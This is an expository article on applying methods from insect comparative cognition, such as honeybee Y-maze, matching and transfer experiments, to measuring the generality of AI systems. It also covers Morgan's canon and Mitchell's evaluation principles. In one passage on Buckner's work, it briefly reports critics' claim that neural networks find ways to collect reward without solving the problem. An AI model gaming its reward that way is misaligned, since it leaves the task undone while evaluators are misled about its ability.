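# Measuring AI generality with methods from insect comparative cognition

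## How insect minds are tested, and why AI evaluators might look

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of learning, memory and problem-solving across species. Primates and birds have been its usual subjects for over a century, and insects came later. Karl von Frisch, the zoologist who discovered the honeybee's dance, wrote in 1962 that a bee's brain was "not made for thinking" and that instinct governed most of its behavior. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, quotes the remark and reviews about three decades of experiments that contradict it. In these experiments, honeybees sorted pictures into categories, matched small numbers of items, and applied rules such as "same" and "above" to things they had never seen.

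The people who ran those experiments could not tell from the score alone whether a subject that kept choosing correctly had learned something it could use elsewhere or had found a simpler way of getting those particular answers right. Evaluators of AI systems have the same problem. Insect researchers have developed a series of steps for telling the two apart, and these steps might also help to measure how general an AI system is, meaning how evenly it copes with different kinds of task.

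### The bee as an experimental subject

A honeybee's brain takes up about one cubic millimetre and holds fewer than a million neurons, according to *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021). A human brain has about 86 billion. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, makes this comparison in *bugs cognitive capabilities*, its list of insect abilities.

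Most experiments on rule learning in bees use free-flying foragers, the older workers that collect food. When a forager finds a good source of sugar, it drinks, carries the load home and returns for more, so the same bee can complete repeated trials. The experimenter marks it with a coloured spot to record its choices separately, then brings it to the test site and lets it drink there with no pictures on display, so that it learns the place first. In one study of bumblebees, a whole colony had access to the arena at once. Giurfa objects that this mixed repeated choices by one bee with choices by others, which undermines the statistics.

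The standard apparatus is the Y-maze, which has an entrance, a small decision chamber, and two arms, each with a picture on its back wall. One picture is paired with sugar water and the other with nothing, plain water, or quinine, which is bitter and serves as punishment. *Aversive Reinforcement Improves Visual Discrimination Learning in Free-Flying Honeybees* (Avarguès-Weber, de Brito Sanchez and colleagues, 2010) describes the routine for a choice between two colours. Each bee used the maze alone and made 15 visits from the hive. If it flew to the right colour, it could drink as much sugar water as it liked. If it chose wrongly, it tasted the other liquid and could then fly across to the sugar. Only the first choice on each visit counted. The experimenters switched the sides in an irregular order, never leaving a colour on the same side more than twice in a row, because a bee that had only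 learned to turn left could otherwise appear to have learned the colour.

After training, the experimenters tested the bee with fresh targets and no reward. For 45 seconds they counted how often the bee touched each target, then they swapped the targets' sides and repeated the test. Rewarded visits between tests kept the bee motivated.

The choice of punishment changed the result. When the two colours were easy to tell apart, quinine made no significant difference, with bees choosing correctly 82% of the time with it and 76% with plain water. When the colours were very similar, the eight bees trained with quinine chose correctly 71% of the time, while the eight trained with water did so 45% of the time, no better than guessing. An experimenter who had used only water would have reported that honeybees cannot tell these colours apart. The bees chose at random when the same colour hung in both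 arms, so they were not smelling the quinine from a distance. The groups were small, but the gap between them was wide. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should check that a procedure pushed bees to their limit before declaring that bees cannot do something.

To test whether bees can learn rules, researchers add a third picture at the entrance to the maze. In delayed matching to sample, the bee sees this sample on its way in and must then choose the arm whose picture matches it. The sample carries no reward and changes between visits, so no single picture is always correct. The bee also has to remember the sample, which it can do for about five seconds.

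### Association, relation and transfer

Associative learning is learning that a stimulus or action predicts reward or punishment, as when a cat learns to run into the kitchen at the sound of the tin opener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes two common forms. In classical conditioning, one stimulus comes to trigger the response to another, as the sound of the tin opener triggers the cat's response to food. In operant conditioning, an animal repeats actions that were rewarded. Associative learning is enough for a bee to choose between blue and yellow.

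Through association, bees can learn that odours A and B each bring sugar on their own but not when mixed, even though simple addition would make the mixture seem twice as promising. Association is therefore a serious possible explanation for success even when a task looks hard.

A relational rule is a rule about the relation between items, such as "same as" or "above", whatever the items are. Someone pairing socks follows a relational rule when they pick the sock that looks like the one in their hand. Unlike a memorised list of pairs, this rule also works for socks they have never seen.

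Transfer means applying what was learned in one setting to material from another, as when a driver drives an unfamiliar hire car. A transfer test gives the subject material it never met in training, usually without reward, so that it cannot learn the right answers during the test.

A matching rule can help a bee choose between two striped patterns it has never seen, but a learned preference for blue cannot. Giurfa therefore takes correct choices on a first encounter with new material as evidence against simple association. The strength of this evidence depends on how new the material is. Bees trained to prefer stripes at a certain angle also prefer unfamiliar patterns with stripes at that angle, but the same orientation detectors in the bee's visual system may respond to both. A simple association between detector and reward would then be enough to explain the preference.

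### Generality and capability

Capability is the level of difficulty up to which a system succeeds on a given kind of task. Generality is how evenly it succeeds across different kinds of task of comparable difficulty. In counting experiments, bees that had learned to match displays by the number of items could do so with two or three items, even when the new display differed in colour, shape and arrangement, but they began to fail at four. Their capability on this kind of task is thus about three items, but we can't infer from this how well they would do with odours or with the relations "above" and "below".

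Suppose two systems take the same four kinds of test, all equally difficult. The first scores 60% on every test. The second scores 100%, 100%, 40% and 0%. Their averages are identical, but the first is much more general, while the second is more useful to anyone who needs only the two things it does perfectly. A chess program that beats every human player is an extreme case of the second profile. Measures of generality also need a common scale of difficulty, because a system's scores may be similar across easy tasks but vary widely across hard ones.

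AI developers mostly report benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the headline result is usually the percentage a model gets right. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives several reasons why such a score can overstate a broader ability. The problems may have been in the training data. A model may also work out an answer from similar problems it has seen, without having the ability the benchmark is meant to test, or it may exploit accidental patterns in the questions. Most reports give only accuracy, so a reader does not learn whether the model would answer the same way twice, or cope with a change of wording that would not trouble a person.

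Tests designed for people also assume that certain abilities occur together. A student who passes a medical licensing exam very probably has many abilities the exam did not test, because in people those abilities tend to accompany the ones it did. This may not be true of a system built differently, in which case evaluators can infer less from a passing score.

Mitchell questions the step from a score on one kind of task to a claim about many kinds, and a perfect score would leave that step just as unsupported. Her argument therefore does not depend on whether today's best models still fail where the models she discusses did. They may not, since her examples run from GPT-3 to o3, which newer models have long overtaken.

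### Why insects in particular

Evaluators could learn much of this from work on apes or infants, but insects are a useful case partly because they are so unlike us. People readily attribute minds to things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic study in which viewers of a film of moving geometric shapes said the shapes were fighting and chasing one another. It also reports the philosopher Dacey's suggestion that researchers might counter this habit by deliberately imagining intelligence in creatures that people seldom think of as intelligent, such as insects. Language models that write fluent, friendly prose constantly encourage people to attribute intelligence to them.

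The opposite error is anthropocentrism, which here means using human abilities, tests or scores as the standard for other kinds of mind. This error is harder to make by accident when studying an animal that sees ultraviolet light and forages by flying between flowers.

Experimenters cannot instruct a bee in words or ask it how it made a choice, so they have to rely on the design of the training and the test, and on what the bee does.

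Insects' small brains make researchers cautious about interpreting their behavior. Perry, Barron and Chittka (2017), in *The frontiers of insect cognition*, write that insect researchers often have "healthy reservations" about crediting their animals with sophisticated cognition, and apply the same caution to their own work. In an experiment by Perry and Barron, honeybees could leave a trial without choosing. The bees left more often when the discrimination was hard, and they did better on the hard trials they chose to take. Researchers who found this pattern in vertebrates have read it as a sign that the animal can judge its own certainty. Perry and colleagues leave open whether the bees did that or relied on simpler associations.

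Because the bee's brain is small and well mapped, researchers can sometimes test directly how it solves a task. Giurfa's *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* describes an experiment in which researchers anaesthetised bees' mushroom bodies, a pair of structures involved in learning and memory. The bees could still learn to tell a rewarded odour from an unrewarded one, but they could not learn a task in which odours A and B were each rewarded with sugar and their mixture was not. The two tasks look alike from outside, but the experiment showed that the bee's brain handles them differently.

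A small brain need not work in a simple way. Chittka and Rossi (2022), in *Social cognition in insects*, suggest that neuron counts may predict cognition no better than overall brain size does when we don't know how the neurons connect. Perry and colleagues go further and write that the task that requires a large brain "remains to be discovered". A low neuron count therefore doesn't show that an insect solved a task simply, but it does prompt people to ask early on whether a simpler process would have produced the same choices. Evaluators of very large AI models have less to prompt them to ask this.

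### What is different about AI, and how little has been written

AI models differ from bees in ways that affect every step of a test. A language model takes instructions in words and will describe its reasoning when asked, though the description may be inaccurate. It has also learned from so much text that an evaluator can rarely be sure a problem is new to it, whereas a bee has almost certainly never seen a pattern that the experimenter has just printed.

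The contrast in training history (everything a subject has experienced or learned from before the test) is not quite so sharp, because foraging bees also have prior experience. Giurfa concedes that experimenters cannot control what their bees learned in the field. He is somewhat reassured that the learning curves in some of these tasks start at chance, though earlier experience may still have made the learning easier.

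Sugar and quinine work in bee experiments because bees seek sugar and avoid quinine. An evaluator has no such reward or penalty to offer a finished model, and works mainly through the wording, examples and format of the task. A poor choice of these could probably hide an ability, much as plain water hid the bees' colour discrimination, but that is an inference from the bee result and would need its own test.

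Little published work connects insect experiments with AI evaluation, and papers that run an insect protocol on an AI model are hard to find. Most of the existing links serve other purposes. AI Impacts catalogues what bees and ants can do with so few neurons, and forecasters have used the bee's brain as a yardstick for the computing power that image recognition takes. Other researchers study bees for ideas about how to build AI. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, for instance, presents a model in which a bee's scanning movements compress a visual scene into a signal that is easier to learn from.

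The calls to borrow methods come from people writing about animals in general. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) urge AI researchers to adopt animal psychologists' methods so that they neither overstate nor understate what AI systems can do. Mitchell (2025) made a similar case from research on babies and animals in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and her written version sets out six principles. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz mention bees only in a list of invertebrates, and the examples in Mitchell's written version include no insects. Anyone who wants to adapt a particular bee experiment for an AI system therefore still has to justify doing so.

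## Stating the claim and its simpler rivals

Before testing what an animal can do, the experimenter should write down the claimed ability and its rival explanations, meaning simpler processes that would produce the same correct choices. The experimenter then writes down what each explanation predicts for every planned test. If all the predictions for a test are the same, that test can't help to choose between the explanations, and it is better to discover this before spending a summer training bees.

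Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, shows what can happen when investigators consider too few rival explanations. Hans seemed to do sums, read clocks and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, observers suspected the trainer of cheating, but Hans could still perform when the trainer was away, and in 1904 an official inquiry declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested whether Hans was watching the questioner's face for a sign to stop tapping. A horse that could add would not need the questioner to know the answer, but Hans failed when the questioner did not know it, and also when he could not see the questioner's face. The signs were involuntary, and Pfungst himself kept giving them even when he tried to suppress them.

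Voudouris and colleagues see a similar mistake in AI research. Image-recognition networks sometimes identified objects more accurately than people, which suggested that they recognised objects as people do. But their accuracy collapsed on images with changes too slight for a person to notice, because they relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

### The "above and below" task

*Conceptualization of above and below relationships by an insect* (Avarguès-Weber, Dyer and Giurfa, 2011) tests whether honeybees can learn a rule about the relative position of two shapes. *Honeybee visual cognition* (Roper, 2017) describes the experiment in detail.

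Each bee first made 15 visits to a Y-maze where one arm showed a reference shape, such as a black cross, and the other a blank sheet. Sugar at the cross drew the bee's attention to it. In a short unrewarded test, the bee then chose between the cross and another shape, each shown alone, and about 70% of touches were on the cross.

The main training took 50 visits. Each arm now showed a cross and a second shape, called the target, which was above the cross in one arm and below it in the other. Half the bees found sugar at "target above" and quinine at "target below", and the other half found the reverse. The target changed from visit to visit among four shapes, including a disc and a set of concentric diamonds, and the pair appeared at different places on the sheet.

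By the end of training, the bees chose correctly about 80% of the time. The experimenters then gave them an unrewarded transfer test with a fifth target, which each bee had seen only in the short test before the main training. Together, the 20 bees chose the correct arrangement just under 70% of the time. Avarguès-Weber, Dyer and Giurfa concluded that the bees had learned the relation between the two shapes.

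Their design ruled out several simpler explanations. Both arms held the same cross and the same target, so the bee could not choose by preferring one shape. The pair's position on the sheet varied, so the bee could not rely on a fixed spot either. A bee that had memorised the four training targets would have had trouble with a fifth. In earlier work, two chimpanzees had learned to tell whether a short line was above or below a longer one, and pigeons had done well on a related task. Dépy et al. (1999) urged caution about both results because nobody had tested the animals on new shapes.

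### What each explanation predicts

Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, describe two rival explanations that this design does not rule out. In the first, the bee finds the cross and checks for empty space. If nothing is below the cross, the target must be above it.

In the second, the bee inspects only the lower shape. When "target above" is rewarded with sugar, the cross is always at the bottom of the correct pattern, so the bee can land if it sees a cross there and leave if it doesn't. A bee rewarded for "target below" can accept anything at the bottom except a cross. Neither bee compares the positions of the two shapes. Guiraud and colleagues repeated the experiment with high-speed cameras, and most of the successful bees appeared to do something like this.

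The table gives predictions for a bee rewarded for "target below".

| Test | Relational rule: "target below the reference shape" | Rival: "anything but a cross at the bottom" | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cross, new target | Correct | Correct | Run in 2011 and again by Guiraud and colleagues |
| New reference shape, new target | Correct | No better than chance, since there is no cross to avoid | Proposal |
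| One shape hidden, leaving a cross alone in one arm and a familiar target alone in the other | No basis for a choice, though the cross may still attract the bee | Chooses the target | Proposal |

Both explanations predict success in the experimenters' test. The 2011 result is good evidence that the bees had learned more than a list of pictures, but it doesn't show which of the two rules they used.

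In the proposed test with a new reference shape, the experimenter would first have to show the bee which of the two shapes was the reference, perhaps by pairing it with sugar on its own, as in the original pre-training. This would make bees rewarded for "target above" poor subjects. They are used to finding sugar when a cross is at the bottom, so they might choose correctly just because the newly sweetened shape is there, without using any relation. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a bee could have learned a real but narrower relation, "below the cross", that did not extend to other reference shapes.

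The test with a hidden shape is easier to run because it repeats the choice the bees faced after pre-training, when they preferred the cross. If they later came to inspect only the lower shape, bees rewarded for "target above" should still choose the cross, while bees rewarded for "target below" should switch to the target. Under the relational rule, there is no reason to expect this difference, because a single shape is not above or below anything. Under the empty-space rule, both groups should choose the cross.

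Roper's thesis shows why it helps to write predictions down. Before filming any bees, he used a simulated bee brain to work out a simple strategy for the task. The bee hovers in front of the cross and compares the view with what it remembers from rewarded visits. He then listed five behaviours to expect from bees using this strategy. For example, they would enter the correct arm no more often than chance, and they would pause at a shape before going to a feeder. If a bee paused at the target first, it would then move to the cross.

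Footage of three bees supported the first two predictions and clearly refuted the third, because the bees hardly ever moved from target to cross. They usually went first to whichever shape was lower, and this failed prediction led Roper to the lower-shape rule. Because he arrived at the rule by watching bees do the task, it fits that footage partly by construction. The two proposed tests would test it more fairly.

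### Morgan's canon and the meaning of "simpler"

When two explanations fit the same results, comparative psychologists have traditionally preferred the simpler one. This principle is known as Morgan's canon, after the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) that we should not credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. On the 2011 result alone, the canon would favour the lower-shape rule.

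Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. A defender of the relational account could therefore cite the experiments in which bees matched a sample to a new picture. But according to *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* (2022), an animal may succeed at matching by responding to how much the pictures vary, without identifying any relation between them. Giurfa, a co-author of the 2011 study, still counts "above" and "below" among the rules that bees can learn.

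It is also hard to say which explanation is simpler. Under the lower-shape rule, the bee has to inspect only one shape instead of two. But the rule takes a different form in each group of bees, with one group accepting only the cross and the other accepting everything else. Under the relational explanation, both groups use the same kind of rule with the direction reversed.

The amount of circuitry an ability uses is also an unclear guide to how advanced it is. Guiraud and colleagues point to models in which quite simple circuits in the bee brain produce supposedly advanced abilities. Associative learning, usually ranked near the bottom, can alter the mushroom bodies so widely that researchers detect the change by sampling a tiny fraction of them. Guiraud and colleagues suggest that the traditional ranking, from simple learning up to abstract concepts, may need fundamental revision.

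Some researchers instead judge simplicity across species. The primatologist Frans de Waal has argued that when closely related animals behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that they share a mental process than that each evolved its own. This argument can favour the richer explanation of a chimpanzee's behaviour, but it gives much weaker support to a rich explanation of a bee's, because the last common ancestor of bees and humans lived more than 500 million years ago.

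Researchers still have good reasons to lean towards the simpler account. It counteracts people's readiness to attribute minds to things. It also gives researchers a reason to look for rival explanations that nobody has thought of, and simple rivals tend to make specific predictions, as Pfungst's did. Overestimating an AI system can do harm, because governments and companies act on claims about what it can do.

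The objection to preferring simpler explanations is that the preference is not evidence that they are correct. An ingenious critic can nearly always devise a simple rule that fits a finished set of results, and a researcher who accepts every such rule will almost never credit an animal with a more complex ability. Denying an ability the animal has is also a mistake. In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposed dropping the preference altogether. He argued that researchers should endorse an explanation, whether it appeals to higher or lower mental processes, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives.

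Fitzpatrick's standard seems better for reaching a verdict. After the 2011 transfer test, the right conclusion was that nobody knew which of the two rules in the table was correct. Morgan's canon is more useful at the planning stage, as a reminder to list simple rivals and design a test that they would fail.

### An idealised picture of human thought

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) that researchers often define an ability by how humans supposedly exercise it, and then exaggerate how well humans do so. He calls this "anthropofabulation". For example, people routinely use the direction of someone's gaze to judge what that person can see, but if an ape does the same, a sceptic may say that it doesn't really understand other minds.

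Buckner extends the argument to AI in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023). Critics had objected that neural networks need too much data, break easily, cannot explain themselves, and find ways to collect reward without solving the problem. He replies that each objection compares the machine with too flattering a picture of people, who often make up reasons for their choices afterwards.

Guiraud and colleagues suggest that people who had not been told the rule in the above and below task might, like the bees, learn to inspect only the lower shape instead of grasping the relation. They say the same of pigeons and primates. When Roper was labelling his videos, he noticed that he found the cross first and then checked where the target was. This uses the relation, but he already knew the rule, so it doesn't settle what an uninstructed person would do.

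The obvious remedy is to give people the same test and judge their answers by the same standard. Mitchell and her colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They asked AI models and people to state the rule as well as produce the answer. The stated rule was the intended one for about 70% of the models' correct grids and about 90% of people's. So people also sometimes got the right answer by an unintended method, though less often than the models did. Those models have since been superseded.

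Buckner's argument makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't strengthen a weak test. If people, bees and baboons all solved the above-and-below task by looking at the lower shape, the task would not show that any of them had used the relation.

### Mitchell's six principles

The principles in Mitchell's 2025 lecture cover much of the same ground for AI evaluators, and a 2026 article in *AI Magazine* followed. The principles ask researchers to:

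1. be aware of their own tendency to see human traits in other things;
2. doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the same behavior;
3. vary the test material to see whether success holds up;
4. be curious about the mechanism behind a good score;
5. distinguish performance from competence, which means asking whether some irrelevant demand of the task is hiding an ability;
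6. study failures, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell thinks the second is perhaps the most important, and that AI evaluators largely ignore it. One of her examples is a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes struggle to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help.

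In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When the team moved the bounce to the other scenes, the infants' preference switched too, and when the climber bounced in both, the infants chose evenly. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that such exchanges are routine in psychology but rare in AI.

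Mitchell's work with Martha Lewis applies the third principle. An earlier study had found that GPT-3 did about as well as people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Lewis gave GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the models did substantially worse. Newer models may do better, but the reasoning is the same as in the table for the bees. A solver with a general grasp of "next in the sequence" should pass both versions, while one that relies on the familiar alphabet should pass only the original.

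Insect researchers routinely follow the third principle, since a transfer test is a variation of the training material. They also have a good record on the fifth, since the quinine experiments showed that a poor choice of punishment could hide an ability. They follow the second too, but not always promptly. The 2011 study controlled for several rival explanations, but Guiraud and colleagues did not publish the lower-shape rule until seven years later.

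They have been weakest on the fourth principle. Guiraud and colleagues complain that most studies of concept learning in animals examine whether the subject can solve a task but not how it does so, and that researchers too readily label behavior "advanced" because it looks clever. This is also a lapse in the first principle. Roper makes a similar criticism of bee research, though he says his own laboratory has shifted its attention from "can" to "how".

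The repeat of the above and below experiment is a good example to follow for the sixth. All the bees in the original study reportedly learned the task, but 8 of the 19 in the repeat did not. Guiraud and colleagues reported these failures and compared the unsuccessful bees with the successful ones. Mitchell would like AI researchers to do the same with the questions a model gets wrong. She adds that people who publish deflating explanations of a model's success are often dismissed as "AI deniers".

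## Transfer tests: does a learned rule hold for new material?

A honeybee can do well in training on a matching task without learning to match. If it sees only blue and yellow, it can learn two separate rules, "after blue, go to blue" and "after yellow, go to yellow". A bee that has learned to choose whatever it saw at the entrance will make the same choices. To find out which a bee has learned, the experimenter has to replace the colours with new stimuli.

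### Matching colours, gratings and odours

Researchers led by Giurfa first did this with honeybees in 2001. One group of bees trained with blue and yellow discs, and another with black-and-white gratings whose stripes were vertical or horizontal. After 60 trials of delayed matching to sample, the experimenters stopped giving sugar and tested each group with the other group's materials.

Both groups mostly chose the picture that matched the sample. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) gives the average as around 75%, both with the training material and in transfer tests. If the colour-trained bees had only been guessing, their choices between gratings would have had a probability below 0.0005, according to Lee's news report from the time, *same difference*. Other bees learned to match odours and then matched colours. Still others learned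 the opposite rule, "choose the picture that differs from the sample", and also applied it to new material.

The review *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* calls the bees' transfer "perfect", although they were wrong about one time in four. The word makes sense if it means that the bees did as well with new material as with old. A subject that scores 75% on both does equally well with new material, while one that drops from 95% to 75% does much worse, even though both have the same transfer score.

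Bees took 60 trials to learn to match, whereas Cope and colleagues point out that a bee can learn in about three that one colour or odour brings sugar. An experimenter who stopped after ten trials would probably have reported that bees cannot match. The choice of training colours can also matter. Chow et al. (2022) taught bumblebees to roll a ball to a goal of the same colour. Bees trained with blue and yellow learned faster than those trained with yellow and orange-red, and the blue-and-yellow group then did very well with a new colour.

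### The flower-constancy objection

A foraging bee tends to keep to one species of flower as long as that species yields nectar or pollen. Some critics have suggested that this habit, known as flower constancy, explains the matching results. A bee that passes a blue disc and then picks blue might just be keeping to the same kind of flower.

Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on reward. A bee keeps to a type of flower because it found food there, but it never found food at the sample at the entrance. A preference for blue also wouldn't help a bee choose between two gratings. In the "difference" version, a bee that chose what it had just seen would be wrong every time.

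The argument from the "difference" version seems the strongest. A critic could propose a looser habit that would carry over to new material, such as approaching whatever the bee saw last, whether or not it brought food. But a bee with this habit should match from the start of training, and Cope and colleagues see hints in the original data of an early bias towards the picture that did not match.

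Giurfa's reply doesn't settle how the bee recognises a match. A picture seen a few seconds ago may produce a weaker response in the bee's brain than a new one, and network models of the task can learn to match from that difference alone.

Successful transfer may also fail to rule out a rival explanation. In another experiment, bees saw three coloured discs at once, two alike and one different. Some learned to choose the odd disc and others to choose one of the pair, and both groups still chose correctly with new colours. Giurfa points out that these bees may have relied on number, since bees can tell one item from two. "Choose the colour that appears once" works with any colours, so changing only the colours cannot separate it from "choose the odd one out".

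### Four grades of transfer

New material can differ a little or a lot from what the subject saw in training. The insect results fall into four rough grades:

- **New example:** another item of the kind used in training, such as a square of a new size.
- **New feature:** a change in something that stayed the same throughout training, such as colour.
- **New kind of stimulus:** gratings after colours, for instance.
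- **New sense:** colours after odours, for instance.

One experiment on size tested both a new example and a new feature. In *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees*, Avarguès-Weber, d'Amaro and colleagues (2014) trained 26 bees with yellow squares and diamonds in six sizes, from 1 to 6 cm a side. Half the bees found sugar at the larger of the two sizes on display and half at the smaller. A 3 cm square could be the larger on one visit and the smaller on another.

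After 80 choices, the bees had an unrewarded test with two new sizes, 2.5 and 4.5 cm, still in yellow. Both groups chose correctly 73% of the time. Then the experimenters replaced the squares with stars in a new colour. The ten bees that saw blue stars did worse but still beat chance, with 64% correct in the "larger" group and 61% in the "smaller" group. The 16 bees that saw violet stars scored 46% and 49%.

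The bees probably failed with the violet stars because they could not see them well enough to compare them, rather than because the rule did not extend to new colours. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues explain that honeybees detect the outlines of shapes with their green-sensitive receptors. To those receptors, the violet stars hardly differed from the grey background, while the blue ones stood out clearly. Training a few bees to tell large violet stars from small ones would test this explanation directly.

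The successful tests also have a weakness. For bees trained to choose the smaller shape, squares of 2 and 3 cm had brought sugar in 80% and 60% of their appearances, and squares of 4 and 5 cm in only 40% and 20%. A bee could therefore have chosen the 2.5 cm shape because similar sizes had usually brought sugar. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues think this unlikely. Testing two sizes beyond the trained range would help to decide. If a bee trained to choose the larger shape preferred a 9 cm square to a 7 cm one, it would be choosing the square less similar to those that had brought sugar.

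*Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* describes a transfer test with numbers. Bees learned to choose the display with fewer items, when each display had one to four. When they then had to choose between one item and an empty display, they chose the empty one.

### Matching by number

Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, tested whether bees that had learned to match identical displays could also match displays that shared only the number of items. About 20 bees trained for three days with two or three blue dots. During training, the correct display was an exact copy of the sample, and the bees' scores levelled off at about 70%.

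The experimenters then scattered the dots into new arrangements. The bees chose correctly 70% of the time after a sample of three dots and 79% after a sample of two. They also succeeded when yellow stars replaced the dots, and when they had to match three blue dots to three yellow lemons. In one test, the wrong display shared a purple flower with the sample to tempt the bees, but most still chose the right number.

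The bees had more trouble with new numbers. They could match three items to three when the alternative was four, a number they had not met in training. But they could not reliably match four to four, and they performed at chance with four against five, four against six, and five against six. The rule held for new colours, shapes and arrangements, but not for larger numbers. Researchers still dispute whether bees in such experiments use number itself or another property of the display that varies with it.

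Most of these tests offered sugar for a correct choice, because bees that repeatedly find nothing stop coming. The bees could therefore have learned during the tests, so Gross and colleagues analysed only first choices. They also note that a bee made at most about four visits per test, while learning a pattern reliably takes 15 to 20 rewarded visits. They tested a new group of bees without a feeder, in fresh parts of the maze that could carry no scent. These bees scored 78% and 74%, but this test covered only the basic task with blue dots.

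### From one sense to another

The honeybees that matched odours and then colours transferred a rule from one sense to another. Other experiments test whether an insect can recognise a particular shape or pattern through a sense it did not use in training. Passing this test doesn't require a relational rule, because the insect only has to recognise one thing it already knows.

In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bees learned how scent was arranged on an artificial flower, for example in a cross or a circle. They then favoured the same pattern when they could see it, without training on the visible version. Solvi and colleagues reported in 2020 that bumblebees can recognise objects across touch and sight.

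In *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, bumblebees could learn both visual patterns and patterns of warmth, but they did not transfer what they learned from either sense to the other. Transfer between scent and sight therefore does not guarantee transfer between other pairs of senses.

The four grades are not in order of difficulty for the bee. Honeybees averaged around 75% when they moved from colours to gratings or back, but only 61% to 64% when they moved from yellow squares to blue stars, which looks like a smaller step to a person. The two experiments used different rules and different scoring, so the gap means little. Still, an evaluator can't assume that new material which looks stranger to people will be harder for the subject.

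### Learned pairings that did not reverse

Some transfer tests use only familiar material but give it a new role. Moreno, de Souza and Reinhard (2012), in *A Comparative Study of Relational Learning Capacity in Honeybees*, taught bees arbitrary pairs. The bees had to choose blue after seeing horizontal stripes at the entrance, and yellow after seeing vertical stripes. A second group learned the same pairs with the colours at the entrance. By the last of six daily sessions, the first group chose correctly 68% of the time and the second group 73%.

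The experimenters then swapped the roles in unrewarded tests, so that bees trained to go from stripes to colours now had to go from colours to stripes. Scores fell to 52% and 48%. In an earlier study, bees had appeared to cope with changes in order, but those tests gave sugar for correct choices, and Moreno and colleagues suspect that the bees learned the new order during the tests. Giurfa's 2025 review reports that bees trained to match a sign such as "N" to a number of items were similarly unable to go from the number back to the sign.

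Moreno and colleagues also tried the task on stingless bees, *Melipona rufiventris*, in Brazil. These bees never performed above chance, although they learned to tell the two colours and the two patterns apart perfectly. Their failure does not seem to extend to all matching, since preliminary work suggests that they quickly learn to choose a picture identical to the sample. The comparison with honeybees is weak because it involved one colony of each species, in different countries, and only eight stingless bees per group. Moreno and colleagues add that using the same apparatus for both species may have put the stingless bees at a disadvantage.

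### Putting five items in order

Transitive inference is the kind of reasoning that concludes Ann is taller than Cara because Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara. To test it in animals, experimenters usually train them with four overlapping pairs drawn from five items. Choosing A over B brings a reward, as does choosing B over C, C over D, and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D, which the animal has never seen together. Each brought a reward in one training pair and none in another, so past reward should not favour either. An animal that has put the items in order should choose B, as pigeons, rats and several kinds of monkey do.

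Honeybees did not transfer a learned rule to new pairs of patterns in Benard and Giurfa's *A Test of Transitive Inferences in Free-Flying Honeybees* (2004). In the first experiment, 12 bees trained with five black-and-white patterns, labelled A to E, over 160 trials, with 40 consecutive trials for each pair. They preferred A over E. Between B and D, their first choices favoured D, the last pattern to bring sugar, but their choices over the whole test were evenly split.

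The refresher trials just before the test help explain this. The bees chose correctly on the last pair they had learned, but they were no better than chance on the first two, and on the third they tended to choose the wrong pattern. They no longer remembered the pairs they needed for the inference. When Benard and Giurfa trained the pairs in shorter, alternating blocks, the bees did not learn them at all. The paper's title attributes the failure to "memory constraints", which seems right. The experiment shows that bees fail the task, but it can't show whether they would draw the inference if they remembered the pairs.

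Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, tried again with odours and 211 harnessed bees. Harnessing the bees let the experimenters control every pairing of odour and sugar, whereas free-flying bees choose how often they try each option. The bees responded by extending the proboscis, the tube they drink through. In all five groups, they responded equally to odours B and D.

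Memory could have been the obstacle here too. The bees had learned each pair that the experimenters tested straight after training. But in the final test, the group trained in order from A to E responded about equally to B, C and D, and no longer showed any sign of the trained distinctions between B and C or between C and D.

Paper wasps did better. In *Transitive inference in Polistes paper wasps* (2019), Tibbetts, Agudelo and colleagues trained two species on pairs of colours, pairing one colour in each with an electric shock. The wasps then chose B more often than D. Paper wasps live in colonies with dominance hierarchies, so it would make sense for them to be good at keeping track of rank.

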